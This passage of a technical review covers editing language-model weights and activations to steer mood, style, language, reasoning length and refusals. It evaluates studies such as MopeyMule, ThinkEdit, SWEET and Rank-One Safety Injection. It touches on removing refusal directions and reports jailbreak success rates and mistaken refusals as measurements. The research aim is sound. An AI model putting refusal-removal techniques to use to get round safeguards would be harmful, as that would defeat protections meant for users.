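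A written prompt can also override a direction. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, derived directions for five standard personality traits from 406 fictional characters, as played by Llama 3.3 70B. They asked the model to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of ten, half extraverted and half introverted. Adding the extraversion direction to the activations shifted its choices as expected. When the system prompt described an extraverted character, the direction had no visible effect at any strength, and the choices followed the description. If weight edits behave similarly, a user could override MopeyMule's mood by describing a cheerful character in the prompt.

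### Subtracting the gloom

In July 2024 grimjim made *Llama-3-Perky-Pat-Instruct-8B* by reversing the weight changes that had produced MopeyMule. The technique came from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), which treats the difference between a model's weights before and after training as a vector that one can add, subtract or combine with others. grimjim took the difference between MopeyMule and the original Llama model and subtracted it from the original. If a weight was 5 in the original and 5.2 in MopeyMule, it became 4.8 in the new model.

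If MopeyMule's edit was a plain amplification of strength a, the result has a familiar form:

W − (W + a r rᵀW − W) = W − a r rᵀW

This is the removal edit at strength a, so with a = 1.2, a component of 3 would become −0.6. Amplifying along −r would have produced MopeyMule again.

grimjim found that the new model seemed more enthusiastic and wrote longer answers, but also that it had "some unhealed damage". The livelier answers make MopeyMule better evidence than it was alone. If the original edit had merely broken something, leaving the model terse, subtracting it would be unlikely to make the model chattier. The two models differ in length as well as mood, however, so the pair fits a direction for gloom, a direction for short answers or a mixture of the two.

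### Allbert and colleagues' 179 traits

In December 2024 Rumi Allbert, James Wiles and Vlad Grankovsky published a much broader study, *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering*. They used 1,500 prompts to compute directions for 179 traits at layer 18 of 32 in a Llama 3 8B model. They found a usable steering strength of 1.3 to 1.4 and sorted the traits into 20 clusters.

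Most of their analysis concerns how the trait vectors relate to one another. They used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first component ran from "neglectful" and "uninterested" to "strategic thinker", and the second from "amiable" and "outgoing" to "unsympathetic". A person might well sort the same words in a similar way. This is reassuring about the vectors, but it is weak evidence about behaviour, because traditional word vectors also put similar adjectives close together.

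The researchers' own table contradicts one of their geometric findings. They looked for the traits closest to a cluster of socially undesirable ones, such as "lustful" and "masochistic", reasoning that these neighbours might be precursors of harmful output. They describe the top five as consistent across three ways of compressing the vectors into a few dimensions. But principal component analysis gave "competitive", "confident", "determined", "bold" and "tenacious", while the other two lists contain none of these and share "machiavellian", "manipulative" and "vindictive". Whether confidence or manipulativeness borders on the undesirable cluster therefore depends on the compression method, and none of the methods involved checking what the model wrote.

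Allbert and colleagues illustrate the model's behaviour with sample chats. They did not count how often the model showed the chosen trait, and they left the effects on its abilities and on long conversations to future work. They also built an interface in which a user could pick a personality, such as "charismatic" or "humble", or mix a new one by adjusting the weights of the principal components, but they chose not to release it, citing safety and ethical concerns.

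Some of the traits also make weak demonstrations. One sample personality was friendly and assertive, but chat models are already friendly, so a friendly answer is little evidence that the edit worked unless the unedited model's answer is shown for comparison. Gloom was a better choice because chat models are not usually gloomy.

Allbert and colleagues gave each of their 179 traits its own vector, so Frising and Balcells misread them as positing a single global direction for personality. Allbert and colleagues also tried steering along the directions of greatest variance in their data, which did not work reliably. This result is more of a problem for the interface. They computed those directions from activations rather than from a set of trait vectors, so the two cases are not identical, but it is unsafe to assume that a principal component that summarises the data well will also make a good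 control.

### Whether the trait edit was weight orthogonalisation

Allbert and colleagues call their method "weight orthogonalization". In this report's notation, their formula for inducing a trait has the form

x' = x − r rᵀx + c r

where x is an activation and c is a fixed amount. The first two terms are directional ablation. The third is a constant, which a change to Llama 3's write matrices cannot supply. The formula is therefore much closer to Marshall and colleagues' affine edit than to the edit behind MopeyMule.

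The rest of their paper supports the same reading. It presents the work as activation engineering, which it defines as steering a model "without changing its weights", and the interface was meant to change personalities in real time. A later paper, *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), also lists it among the first applications of activation engineering to personality.

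The mislabelling matters when people cite the paper, because it supports the idea that personality traits have usable directions but does not show that a weight edit can install those traits. The paper's range of 1.3 to 1.4 falls within the 1.1 to 1.4 that Xu and Sheng later found best for amplification, but the two ranges belong to different formulas, so the agreement is a coincidence as far as anyone knows.

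### How far sample conversations can be trusted

One convincing example is enough to prove that an effect exists, and MopeyMule is such an example for mood. Anyone can check failspy's claim by downloading the weights and talking to the model. The samples are also ordinary open-ended conversation, which is a strength because steering that changes multiple-choice answers may not change open-ended ones. In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) describe a steered Llama 2 model that agreed to be reprogrammed when the question was multiple choice but declined when asked the same question without the options.

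Samples can mislead about how often an effect occurs, even when nobody has picked the flattering ones. Pres and colleagues steered a model towards short-term thinking and asked whether it would take a new car now or wait a year for a better one. The model's answer was to wait, so the steering appeared to have failed. But the model had assigned a probability of 39% to the next word that led to waiting and 39% to a word that led to taking the car now. failspy generated the MopeyMule samples at a temperature of 0.01, at which the model nearly always outputs its most probable token. That makes the samples repeatable, but it would also hide any near-ties of this sort.

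The mood may also reinforce itself, because a chat model's earlier replies are part of its input. In MopeyMule's samples, the sighing starts only after two merely curt answers about the moon. If those replies were all part of one conversation, the later ones partly imitate the earlier ones and can't count as separate successes. Choosing the direction by eye adds another bias, because the best of about thirty candidates on a handful of prompts will usually look better on those prompts than on new ones.

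Researchers have tested activation addition far more than weight orthogonalisation, and its effect varies a great deal between prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which some inputs responded strongly to a vector, some did not respond, and some moved the wrong way. A few sample chats could happen to include only inputs that respond strongly.

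Generality is hard to demonstrate with examples because people rarely publish the traits that failed, though anakin87's note about Italy is an exception. A difference of means always produces some vector, so having 179 vectors does not mean that all of them work as controls. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) scored 53 traits from 0 to 100 in two models, with and without activation addition. They called a trait steerable if it scored below 70 without steering and gained at least 10 points with it. By that standard, 28 traits were steerable in Qwen3-8B and 18 in gpt-oss-20b. The models already showed most of the others without steering. Sarcasm, exaggeration and sycophancy were easy to steer in both models, but several personality traits that were steerable in Qwen3-8B resisted steering in gpt-oss-20b.

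Style traits vary just as much in how easily they can be induced. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) also tested two models and found that bullet points and a formal tone were among the easiest traits to induce in both, while rhyme was among the hardest. The rhyme result is somewhat at odds with the demonstration of a Llama model steered to rap, although the methods differ and only some lines of a rap need to rhyme. Xu and Sheng later measured both rap and sadness using the plain weight edit.

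## Controlled tests of tone, language and format

Xu and Sheng's March 2026 paper reports how many answers show the intended style, a count the sample chats lacked. It also compares the edit with a written instruction and with further training. Most of its figures come from Llama 3 8B, the model that failspy turned into MopeyMule.

### The styles and the judge

The main comparison covers eight styles. Xu and Sheng used a system prompt to induce each one, and their appendix gives prompts for optimism, pessimism, brevity, long-windedness, emojis, poetry, rap, and answering only in Chinese, Japanese or French. The poetry prompt specifies Shakespeare's vocabulary and iambic pentameter, and the brevity prompt sets a 50-word limit.

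As with the rapping Llama, each layer gave a candidate direction. anakin87 had chosen among the candidates by eye, but Xu and Sheng showed GPT-4 sample answers from each layer and asked it to pick the best. They then amplified the chosen direction in the write matrices.

The template they print for choosing a layer has GPT-4 identify the layer that produces the fewest refusals, and it doesn't mention style. They may have used a different template for the style experiments. If they used this one throughout, they may have chosen a poor layer for some styles, and the results would understate what the method can do. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess which template they used.

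The test questions came from the Vicuna benchmark, a set of 80 open-ended questions on subjects such as writing, general knowledge and maths. GPT-4 scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 10 and classified the answer as reflecting the style or not. Style adherence is the share of answers classified as reflecting the style.

### Edit against instruction

These are the averages for Llama 3 8B:

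| Method | Quality | Style adherence |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 7.62 | 0.99 |
| Preference fine-tuning | 7.71 | 0.82 |
| Weight edit | 7.13 | 0.95 |
| Weight edit, then preference fine-tuning | 7.95 | 0.96 |

Preference fine-tuning trains a model on pairs of answers, teaching it to favour the better one of each pair.

An adherence of 0.95 is high for an edit that needs no training and no instruction at the time of use. This result makes it much less likely that MopeyMule was a lucky case. But a system prompt worked better on both measures. If Xu and Sheng put all 80 questions to the model in all eight styles, the edit failed about 32 times out of 640 and the system prompt about 6 times. They write that the edit adheres to styles better than system prompts do, but their averages show this only for mixed styles.

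The edit followed by fine-tuning had the best quality score. Its adherence was also well above fine-tuning alone, so most of the style probably came from the edit. However, this combination needs training, and the edit's main advantage was avoiding it.

The two measures overlap because the instructions for the quality score list adherence to the style along with helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. An answer in the wrong style should therefore lose marks for quality too. This may be why a strength of 1.0 scored worse on *both* measures than the stronger setting Xu and Sheng chose as optimal, a result they do not explain. A weaker edit would normally do less damage to the answers, but here the loss of style may have lowered the quality score as well.

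The adherence test is also lenient. It tells GPT-4 to answer no only if the response clearly lacks the style. The paper's sample answers, in which the edited model introduces itself, suggest that this matters:

- The optimistic sample is a stock self-introduction that the unedited model could easily have written.
- The concise sample runs to 73 words, although the prompt behind it allowed 50.
- The rap uses the phrase "mic's best friend" six times in a few lines.
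- The poetic sample piles up metaphors but contains no "thee" or "thou", so the edit seems to have captured ornate writing in general and lost Shakespeare.

The pessimism is unmistakable in the pessimistic sample, where the model offers to wait for questions "until the inevitable heat death of the universe". But with only one sample per style, readers can't tell how often weaker samples occurred or how GPT-4 marked them.

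Human readers notice steered emotions. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) added emotion vectors to the activations of a Llama 3 8B variant at a range of strengths, and 190 people rated the resulting texts from 0 to 7. Between no steering and the strongest setting, perceived disgust rose from 0.75 to 4.86, fear from 0.85 to 4.80 and sadness from 1.35 to 3.54, but surprise didn't rise. The texts became harder to understand at high strengths, and the researchers recommend a setting a little under half the maximum.

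Their study also gives some idea of how far to trust an automatic judge. A language model's comprehensibility ratings correlated well with people's on average (0.776), but individual correlations ranged from 0.157 to 0.985. People's ratings of anger rose from 0.91 to 3.10, but a separate emotion classifier barely detected the anger and scored much of it as disgust. GPT-4 is a far more capable judge than that classifier, but an average over eight styles could still hide a style it misjudges.

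### Long conversations

Xu and Sheng also tested the advantage of not needing a prompt in conversations of up to 40 turns, using a context window (the text that a model can read at once) of 8,192 tokens. When the window filled, their software deleted the oldest text first. At about turn 36 it deleted the system prompt, and adherence to the style dropped to zero. Repeating the prompt at every turn preserved the style, but the repetitions used 40% of the window, which was full by turn 23. The edited model kept to its style in more than 98% of answers throughout.

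Adherence collapsed at turn 36 because the deletion rule removed the system prompt. Software can delete old messages instead and keep the prompt, which takes up a few hundred tokens. Adherence stayed high before the prompt was removed, so the test gives no evidence that a prompted style fades over a conversation. According to the paper, the edit effectively doubles the usable window compared with repetition, but going from 60% of the window to all of it is a gain of two-thirds.

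### Mixed styles

For mixed styles, the edit had higher average adherence than a system prompt. In Xu and Sheng's sample of pessimism plus poetry, the output describes the question as one "that doth pierce my very soul" and the model as a creature of darkness. This sample reads more like Shakespeare than the purely poetic one does.

The mixture results call for caution for two reasons. GPT-4 gave a single yes or no for each combination, and an answer that shows only one of the two styles may not "clearly lack" the combined style. Pessimism and poetry may also be easy to combine. Their separate samples open with nearly the same sentence, one about the heart of existential dread and the other about the heart of existence. If the two directions overlap, amplifying their sum is much like amplifying either one. Combining brevity with ornate language would be a harder test.

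*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) reports that steering activations with several personality vectors at once often causes interference, because the shift from one vector distorts the activations that the others act on. Weight edits also change what later layers receive, so combining them may cause the same problem.

### Other languages

Xu and Sheng also made directions for individual languages and report that these reliably switch the model into the target language. GPT-4 scored the edited Llama 3 8B at 7.25 in French, 7.18 in German, 7.10 in Italian, 7.05 in Portuguese, 6.85 in Chinese and 6.60 in Japanese, compared with 7.89 for the English baseline. Some of this gap may not come from the edit, because Meta trained Llama 3 mostly on English text and the model would probably write worse Japanese than English even if prompted to use each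 language.

Language is a good target for difference of means because nearly every token of a French answer differs from its English counterpart, and the model already has to track which language it is writing in. The switch was incomplete, though, as the model left technical terms such as "Blockchain" and "Astrophysics" in English when the question was in English. Xu and Sheng attribute this to the French equivalents being rare in the training data. But French has an ordinary word for astrophysics, so the model may instead have copied the term from the question.

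The edit also worked on LLaVA-1.5, a model that describes images, but the one printed example is not very convincing. The original description of a street scene lists a stop sign, a car and some passers-by. In the supposedly pessimistic version, the sign stands "as if guarding the threshold to another world", which the paper calls metaphorical and which is hardly gloomy.

### Knowledge and truthfulness

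To check for lasting damage, Xu and Sheng ran seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and common sense on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. All fourteen scores fell. TruthfulQA fell the most, by about 3.4 points in both models, going from 59.05 to 55.64 in Llama 3 8B. No other score fell by more than 1.3 points, and MMLU on Llama 3 8B went from 69.24 to 68.75.

Apart from the one on TruthfulQA, these losses are small, far smaller than the one in *Mind the Performance Gap*. But in most of the seven tests, the model chooses between fixed answers and writes little or nothing. MopeyMule became vague in free conversation, and these tests might not detect that kind of damage. The paper also gives one figure per test for style edits in general, so it doesn't show whether rap lowers scores more than pessimism does.

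The drop in TruthfulQA score is close to the largest that Arditi and colleagues saw, but their explanation, which involved refusals, fits a style edit less well. Xu and Sheng seem to have removed refusals before applying styles in some experiments, but in their safety tests the style-edited Llama 3 8B still refused nearly all harmful requests, answering 7% compared with 5% before the edit. Xu and Sheng suggest that the edit makes the model slightly more likely to state unverified claims confidently.

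Activation steering can harm truthfulness much more. In *StyliTruth*, Shen, Sun and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen1.5 14B to write like *Dream of the Red Chamber*, a classic Chinese novel, and tested it on TruthfulQA in Chinese. Ordinary activation addition reduced the share of answers that were both true and informative from 68% to 29%. In a similar experiment in English, a model steered towards Shakespeare was asked which birds can add as well as humans, and it said that parrots, magpies and canaries have some ability.

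Shen and colleagues traced the problem to attention heads that respond to both style and truth. The style and truth directions overlapped more in those heads than in others, so steering style also affected truth. When they made the two sets of directions perpendicular and then steered towards both style and truth, the share of true and informative answers rose to 50%. A weight edit could likewise subtract any truth component from the style direction before amplifying it.

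As a smaller side effect, style edits also raised an automatic measure of toxicity, from 0.11 to 0.16 in Llama 3 8B and from 0.10 to 0.20 in Llama 2 7B. Xu and Sheng attribute this mainly to the blunter wording of styles such as pessimism, and found no explicit profanity or personal attacks.

### Where the edit fails

Xu and Sheng describe two failures. In the first, the edited model refuses a harmful request with a brief stock apology, and the style vanishes at once. They suspect that the refusal direction is strong enough to overwhelm the style. Normalisation could have this effect, as it does with strong amplification. Alternatively, a stock apology may contain too little of the style to amplify. Diallo and colleagues chose an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 because it responded better to style vectors than the standard model did. This fits the first explanation, although the variant may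 differ in other ways.

The second failure came when Xu and Sheng tried to create a specific character, "a botanist specializing in subtropical orchids", with a weight edit. The answers were inconsistent and lacked the expertise the model showed when prompted to play the same character. They conclude that an edit can only activate patterns the model already has and cannot add new knowledge.

This is true of the method, but it can't be the whole explanation here, because the prompt didn't add any knowledge about orchids either. The model must already have had it. As with anakin87's prompt about Italy, averaging probably lost whatever depended on the question. It might keep a scholarly tone and a tendency to use Latin names, but not what the botanist ought to say about root rot.

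A benchmark of activation steering shows the same pattern. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, set targets at three levels of detail. For enthusiasm, the broadest target is an enthusiastic answer, the middle one is celebratory emphasis, and the narrowest is an answer containing the word "hooray". They scored each method from 0 to 4 on a combination of hitting the target, following the instruction and writing fluently. These are the scores for sentiment in Gemma 2 9B:

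| Method | Broad target | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 3.18 | 3.39 | 2.99 |
| Difference of means | 2.92 | 2.68 | 0.08 |
| Trained vector | 3.21 | 2.53 | 1.64 |

Difference of means nearly matched the prompt on the broad target but failed almost completely on exact wording. The same happened with personality and language features, and in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The orchid botanist character depends on many specific words rather than on one required word.

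The trained vector did much better at exact wording, although it also adds just one direction to the activations. So averaging seems to cause part of the failure, and a better way of finding the direction might recover some of the detail, though perhaps not much, since the trained vector scored only 0.78 on the same kind of target in Llama 3.1 8B.

Other experiments suggest that steering can outperform prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) describes steering methods designed to reproduce the effect of a prompt. On a set of persona tests, the best of the versions that acted on every layer beat prompting in all three models, and a simpler version that added constant vectors beat it in two. The method in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, which can use several directions at once, also beat prompting on personality and emotion in all three models tested. Prompting still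 did better on AxBench, a benchmark that mostly tests specific topics. Broad moods and traits again look like the best targets for steering, but a single difference of means may not be the best way to steer them.

### Other ways of putting style into weights

No independent group appears to have repeated Xu and Sheng's style experiments. In related work, *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues add the weight differences between models trained on contrasting styles to a base model at an adjustable strength. Their method is close to how grimjim made a cheerful model out of MopeyMule, except that it requires training the contrasting models first. Glass and colleagues use amplification itself, but the only aspect of style they edit is answer length.

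Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, developed a more selective version of the edit. Xu and Sheng amplify a direction by the same factor in every write matrix. Sun and colleagues instead treat each attention head and each MLP neuron as a separate component with its own strength. In the notation used above, component i becomes

Wᵢ' = Wᵢ + aᵢ r rᵀWᵢ

where r is the direction for that component's layer. The strength aᵢ depends on what the component writes on average. If it usually writes towards the behaviour, aᵢ is positive and the edit amplifies it. If it usually writes against the behaviour, aᵢ is negative and the edit weakens it. Components with little connection to the behaviour get a strength of zero and stay as they were.

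This avoids a weakness of uniform amplification, which also strengthens the layers that work against the intended style. It should also do less damage, because it leaves many components unchanged. Like the plain edit, it requires no training. Sun and colleagues tested it on safety, truthfulness and the length of a model's reasoning, but not on tone, so it is still unknown whether it would be better at making a model rap or sound pessimistic.

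## Controlled tests on how models reason

Xu and Sheng needed GPT-4 to judge the style of their edited models. Maths problems are a stricter test because they have right answers, and two studies have used them to find out whether removing a direction can make a model reason better. Both edited reasoning models, which write out their working (a reasoning trace) before they answer, and changed only the parts that seemed responsible for a fault.

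### Very short reasoning

In *ThinkEdit*, Sun, Yan and Weng (2025) studied models that sometimes write very little reasoning and then get an easy problem wrong. These were small Qwen and Llama models trained to reason on outputs from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The main tests cover versions with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters, all now old.

To find a direction, the researchers ran each model on 2,000 school-level word problems from the training set of GSM8K, a standard maths test. At each layer, they averaged the activations for traces of more than 1,000 tokens and subtracted the average for traces of fewer than 100.

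The long and short traces in this contrast can come from different problems, and models tend to write more about harder ones, so the direction may partly represent difficulty. The contrast behind MopeyMule avoids this confound because it used the same prompts in both conditions.

Before editing any weights, Sun and colleagues added the direction to the activations while the models ran, which changed the length of the reasoning as intended. On GSM8K, longer reasoning raised the 8B model's accuracy by about 10% but lowered the 1.5B model's by about 10%. On the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions, pushing towards short reasoning lowered accuracy. Pushing towards long reasoning had no clear benefit on these problems, and strong pushes often did harm. Because these results come from activation addition, they are only limited evidence of how well a weight edit would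 work. They do suggest that a weight edit could aim just to remove whatever drives very short reasoning, without making all reasoning longer.

### Editing a few attention heads

Each attention head has its own slice of the output matrix and adds its own vector to the residual stream. Sun and colleagues averaged each head's output over the short traces and scored it by how far that average pointed towards short reasoning:

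score = −rᵀ(head's average output on short traces)

Here r is the unit vector towards long reasoning. Only a few heads scored highly, and most of them were in the middle layers, where steering also had the largest effect. The researchers then removed r from the output slices of the top-scoring heads, using the same projection as weight orthogonalisation. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, they edited 2% of the heads, or about 0.1% of the model's weights. In the version published that November, they edited 4%, or 0.2%.

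Removing the short-reasoning direction from a few heads can make the stream's total along it negative, whereas removing it from every write matrix brings the total to zero. Suppose three heads write 3, 1 and −2 along the direction, for a total of 2. Editing all three leaves 0, but editing only the first leaves −1, which is towards long reasoning. Because the score selects heads that write towards short reasoning, deleting their contributions moves the average towards long reasoning without any amplification.

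The other heads, the MLPs and the embedding matrix still write along the direction, so the edit is no longer equivalent to directional ablation. That is probably an advantage here, since a full edit would remove the fault but also the model's ability to be brief when a question is simple.

Removing the heads' contribution may not be enough in some cases. *Keel* (2026) describes a small vision-language model that often repeated itself until it ran out of room to answer. A frontier AI model, acting as the editor, found directions associated with repetition in four attention heads. Repetitive cut-offs on a diagnostic set fell from 25.0% to 13.3% at an edit strength of 1, which removes the component along those directions, and to 7.1% at a strength of 2, which reverses it.

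### What ThinkEdit gained

Sun and colleagues ran five maths tests ten times each and averaged the scores. They also tried a much simpler remedy, which was to append the word "Wait" to any trace under 500 tokens so that the model would carry on. Averaged over the three models and five tests, the paper's results give these gains in percentage points:

| Change | Shortest 5% of answers | All answers |
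|---|---|---|
| Edit 2% of heads | 5.44 | 2.43 |
| Edit 4% of heads | 6.39 | 2.91 |
| Edit 8% of heads | 7.32 | 3.08 |
| Append "Wait" | 2.06 | 0.88 |

(The published abstract gives the overall gain from editing 4% of heads as 3.34%. That is the same 2.91 points, expressed as a share of the original accuracy.)

About half of that overall gain comes from one model on one test. The 1.5B model's score on elementary maths questions from MMLU rose from 68.5% to 90.7%. The researchers read its answers and found that the unedited model sometimes ignored the multiple-choice format, while the edited one followed it more reliably. Following the format more reliably is an improvement, but not clearly one in reasoning. Without this result, the average gain is about 1.5 points.

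Most of the remaining gain is on GSM8K, where the three models improved by 3.0, 7.2 and 5.4 points. Very short reasoning may not have been the main problem there. In all three unedited models, the shortest 5% of GSM8K answers were more accurate than average. Only about a quarter of each model's gain came from the shortest fifth of its answers, not much more than the 20% expected from an even spread.

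The edit lengthened reasoning on GSM8K by around half in each model. Sun and colleagues report that overall length barely changed (−0.27%), but hard problems with traces thousands of tokens long dominate that average. On the shortest GSM8K answers, appending "Wait" produced longer traces but lower accuracy than editing 2% of heads, which suggests that extra length isn't the whole explanation.

### Irrelevant information

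In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used weight edits to address a different fault. Adding an irrelevant fact to a maths problem can make a model get it wrong. For example, a question about the cost of train tickets might mention that the station has four platforms. Such additions cut average accuracy from 65.2% to 53.7% across the five reasoning models tested.

For each model, they collected 20 problems from MATH-500, a subset of MATH, that the model solved in their original form but not with the distractor. They then computed two directions at each layer. For the token-level direction, they fed the model the same reasoning trace after each version of the problem and compared activations at the points where its next-token predictions differed most. Because the trace is identical, only the distractor can account for the difference. For the sequence-level direction, they let the model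 write its own trace for each version and compared the average activations. This is closer to ThinkEdit's method, and it picks up anything that changes when a model is confused, including a tendency to repeat the same reasoning. Both directions are differences of means, adjusted to give less weight to activation values that varied a lot between pairs.

The edit is a projection, which Fu and colleagues say they adapted from Arditi and colleagues. They applied it only to parts of the model that push towards the fault, removing the token-level direction from MLP neurons (each has one column of the MLP's output matrix) and the sequence-level direction from attention heads. The selection was still broad, covering a quarter of the neurons that pushed towards the fault and every head that did. In Qwen3 4B, that meant 824 heads, roughly 70% of the total.

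They tested the edited models on five sets of maths problems, each with and without distractors written by another language model. For comparison, they adapted activation steering, ThinkEdit and Sun and colleagues' later method, Steer2Edit, to the same task. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, across the five models:

| Method | Original problems | With distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 65.2 | 53.7 |
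| Activation steering | 68.4 | 60.1 |
| ThinkEdit, adapted | 66.0 | 57.9 |
| Steer2Edit, adapted | 67.3 | 60.1 |
| SWEET, heads only | 67.9 | 61.1 |
| SWEET, neurons only | 65.3 | 63.5 |
| SWEET, both | 67.2 | 65.5 |

The full edit recovered 11.8 points on problems with distractors and slightly improved accuracy on the original problems. Ordinary activation steering gave the highest accuracy on the original problems and beat the adapted ThinkEdit on both measures. Editing selected weights is therefore not always better than adding a vector everywhere.

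Fu and colleagues also checked whether the edit changed the intended behaviour. The unedited models repeated wording from the distractor in 63.9% of their answers. Removing the token-level direction cut this to 14.4%, while removing the sequence-level direction left it at 63.5%. A language model judge also compared traces without labels showing which came from the edited model. It rated the token-level edit as reducing attention to the distractor in 51.6% of cases and increasing it in 4.4%. In most of the remaining cases, its verdict depended on the order of the traces. Two other judges gave results in the same overall direction, but by smaller margins.

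Another comparison makes the accuracy gain look less specific to distractors. The researchers stopped the unedited models' reasoning at 4,096 tokens and made them answer. This raised accuracy on problems with distractors to 62.4%, nearly three-quarters of the 11.8-point gain from the full edit. In many of the original failures, the model had probably kept reasoning until it reached its limit of 16,384 tokens. The full edit still scored about three points higher than the early cutoff, so it did more than stop overlong reasoning.

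ThinkEdit lengthened reasoning on easy problems, whereas SWEET shortened answers to problems with distractors by 23%, and accuracy rose on both kinds of problem. Length may matter less in itself than as a sign of different faults, such as skipping steps in the first case and repeating them in the second.

### Does it matter where the edit goes?

Both studies locate a behaviour before editing it, on the assumption that a few components are responsible. The best evidence that location matters comes from the tests Fu and colleagues used to choose settings for the adapted ThinkEdit. Average accuracy across original problems and problems with distractors rose from 77.3% with no edit to 81.5% with 5% of heads edited, then fell to 76.8% with 25% edited and 64.7% with all of them edited.

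But the reason may not be that the behaviour sits in only a few heads. On the same problems, SWEET's edit to every head that pushed *towards* the fault scored 82.7%. The directions may not have been identical, but the main difference is that the edit to all heads also deleted the contributions of heads that pushed the other way. Leaving those heads alone seems to matter most, as in the example with 3, 1 and −2. An edit can cover most of a model's heads without doing damage if it deletes only contributions that push towards the fault.

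Other results suggest that these behaviours are spread out. Removing the sequence-level direction from a small share of MLP neurons worked about as well as removing it from the heads, giving 61.9% accuracy on problems with distractors compared with 61.1% for the heads. In ThinkEdit, editing 8% of heads gave slightly larger average gains than editing 4%. Applying both of SWEET's directions to both heads and MLP neurons lowered average accuracy, mainly because the 1.5B model fell from 52.0% to 39.2% on problems with distractors. The 7B and 32B models did slightly better on those problems, so the amount of editing that lowers accuracy seems to vary by model.

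Neither study reports what happens when the same edit removes a random direction, or the right direction from randomly chosen heads. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) shows why these controls matter. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra edited four MLP output matrices in a small model to reinforce a direction connected with failed spatial reasoning. The edited model solved 31 of 128 problems on one test and 65 of 200 on another. With a random change of the same size, the model solved 26 and 67, and the unedited model solved 34 and 69. The chosen direction had no clear advantage over a random change, which would have been hard to see without the random control.

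*A Bias in Disguise* (2026) varied the location of its edits at random, in a small model prone to endless loops of thinking. The edits trained a small number of weights instead of projecting anything out. Training 1,398 randomly chosen weights failed, but training 139,750, or 0.016% of the model, worked. This result may not carry over to orthogonalisation, because training can adapt whichever weights are chosen and a projection cannot. Still, it shows that a tiny edit can succeed without locating the behaviour first.

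Random controls matter less for SWEET's token-level direction than for the other edits. A random edit is unlikely to cut repetition of the distractor by more than three-quarters while also raising accuracy, though it might stop a model from rambling. The missing control is a more serious problem for ThinkEdit, because its gains are smaller and one of the largest involved answer format.

### Problems unlike the source

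ThinkEdit helps less on problems unlike those used to find its direction. The average gain was 5.2 points on GSM8K but only about half a point on each of the three sets of MATH problems. For most of the models, the MATH gains were within the usual variation between runs. In a 32B model tested separately, GSM8K improved by 2.3 points and the MATH scores did not improve. One reason may be that models already reason at length on hard problems, so there is less overly short reasoning to correct. Sun and colleagues say that the edit may do little for models that are already verbose.

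SWEET's directions transferred better to other datasets. They came from MATH-500, where accuracy on problems with distractors rose by 13.7 points. Accuracy rose more on problems from the American AMC competitions (16.4 points) and China's university entrance exam (14.5), and less on GSM-Symbolic, a variant of GSM8K (8.3), and the much harder AIME competition (6.2). The better transfer may come from comparing two versions of the same problem, which makes the direction less likely to pick up the subject or difficulty of the source problems.

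Even so, the distractors were all of one kind, and some losses don't show in the averages. Qwen3 4B's accuracy on AIME problems *without* distractors fell from 54.4% to 40.0%, or from 49 to 36 of the 90 problems. Both studies tested only maths, so they offer no evidence on whether the edits would help or harm a model writing code, weighing a legal argument or deciding which facts in a medical history are relevant.

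## Strengthening refusals and reducing mistaken ones

Researchers have used weight orthogonalisation and related edits to improve refusals as well as to remove them. Some want a model to refuse harmful requests more reliably, while others want to stop it refusing harmless requests that sound harmful, such as "how do I kill a Python process?" A useful test has to count both harmful answers and mistaken refusals, because a model can avoid either one entirely by refusing everything or nothing.

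### Rank-One Safety Injection

In August 2025 Abu Shairah and colleagues proposed Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI), which applies the mean-row rule to every write matrix. They found the safety direction by difference of means, using 50 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They tested ROSI on nine chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, all of which already had safety training.

To measure refusals, they gave each model 550 harmful instructions and had a classifier, Llama Guard 3, judge the answers. To measure the cost, they used 512 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, the collection that failspy used for MopeyMule. They also tried several sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals. These are the results for six of the models, in per cent, before and after the edit:

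| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | WildJailbreak prompts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi 6B | 81.3 → 99.5 | 99.6 → 97.7 | 89.4 → 44.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 79.5 → 92.7 | 99.2 → 95.9 | 18.7 → 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3 | 98.6 → 91.4 | 91.8 → 58.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 89.8 → 99.6 | 99.6 → 98.6 | 93.7 → 61.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8 → 100 | 100 → 99.0 | 90.7 → 36.7 |
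| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2 → 99.1 | 99.6 → 99.6 | 14.8 → 1.8 |

Yi 6B improved the most at refusing harmful requests. It failed to refuse about 103 of the 550 harmful requests before the edit and about 3 afterwards, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from about 2 to 12 out of 512. The smallest Qwen model had the largest increase in mistaken refusals, from about 7 to 44.

Abu Shairah and colleagues point out that even the small models gained more on harmful requests than they lost on harmless ones. But comparing percentage points treats the two kinds of request as equally common. If 100 of every 10,000 requests were harmful, then on these figures the edit to the smallest Qwen model would add about 9 correct refusals and about 710 mistaken ones. That could still be worthwhile if a harmful answer is bad enough, but it is a much less attractive trade than the percentages suggest.

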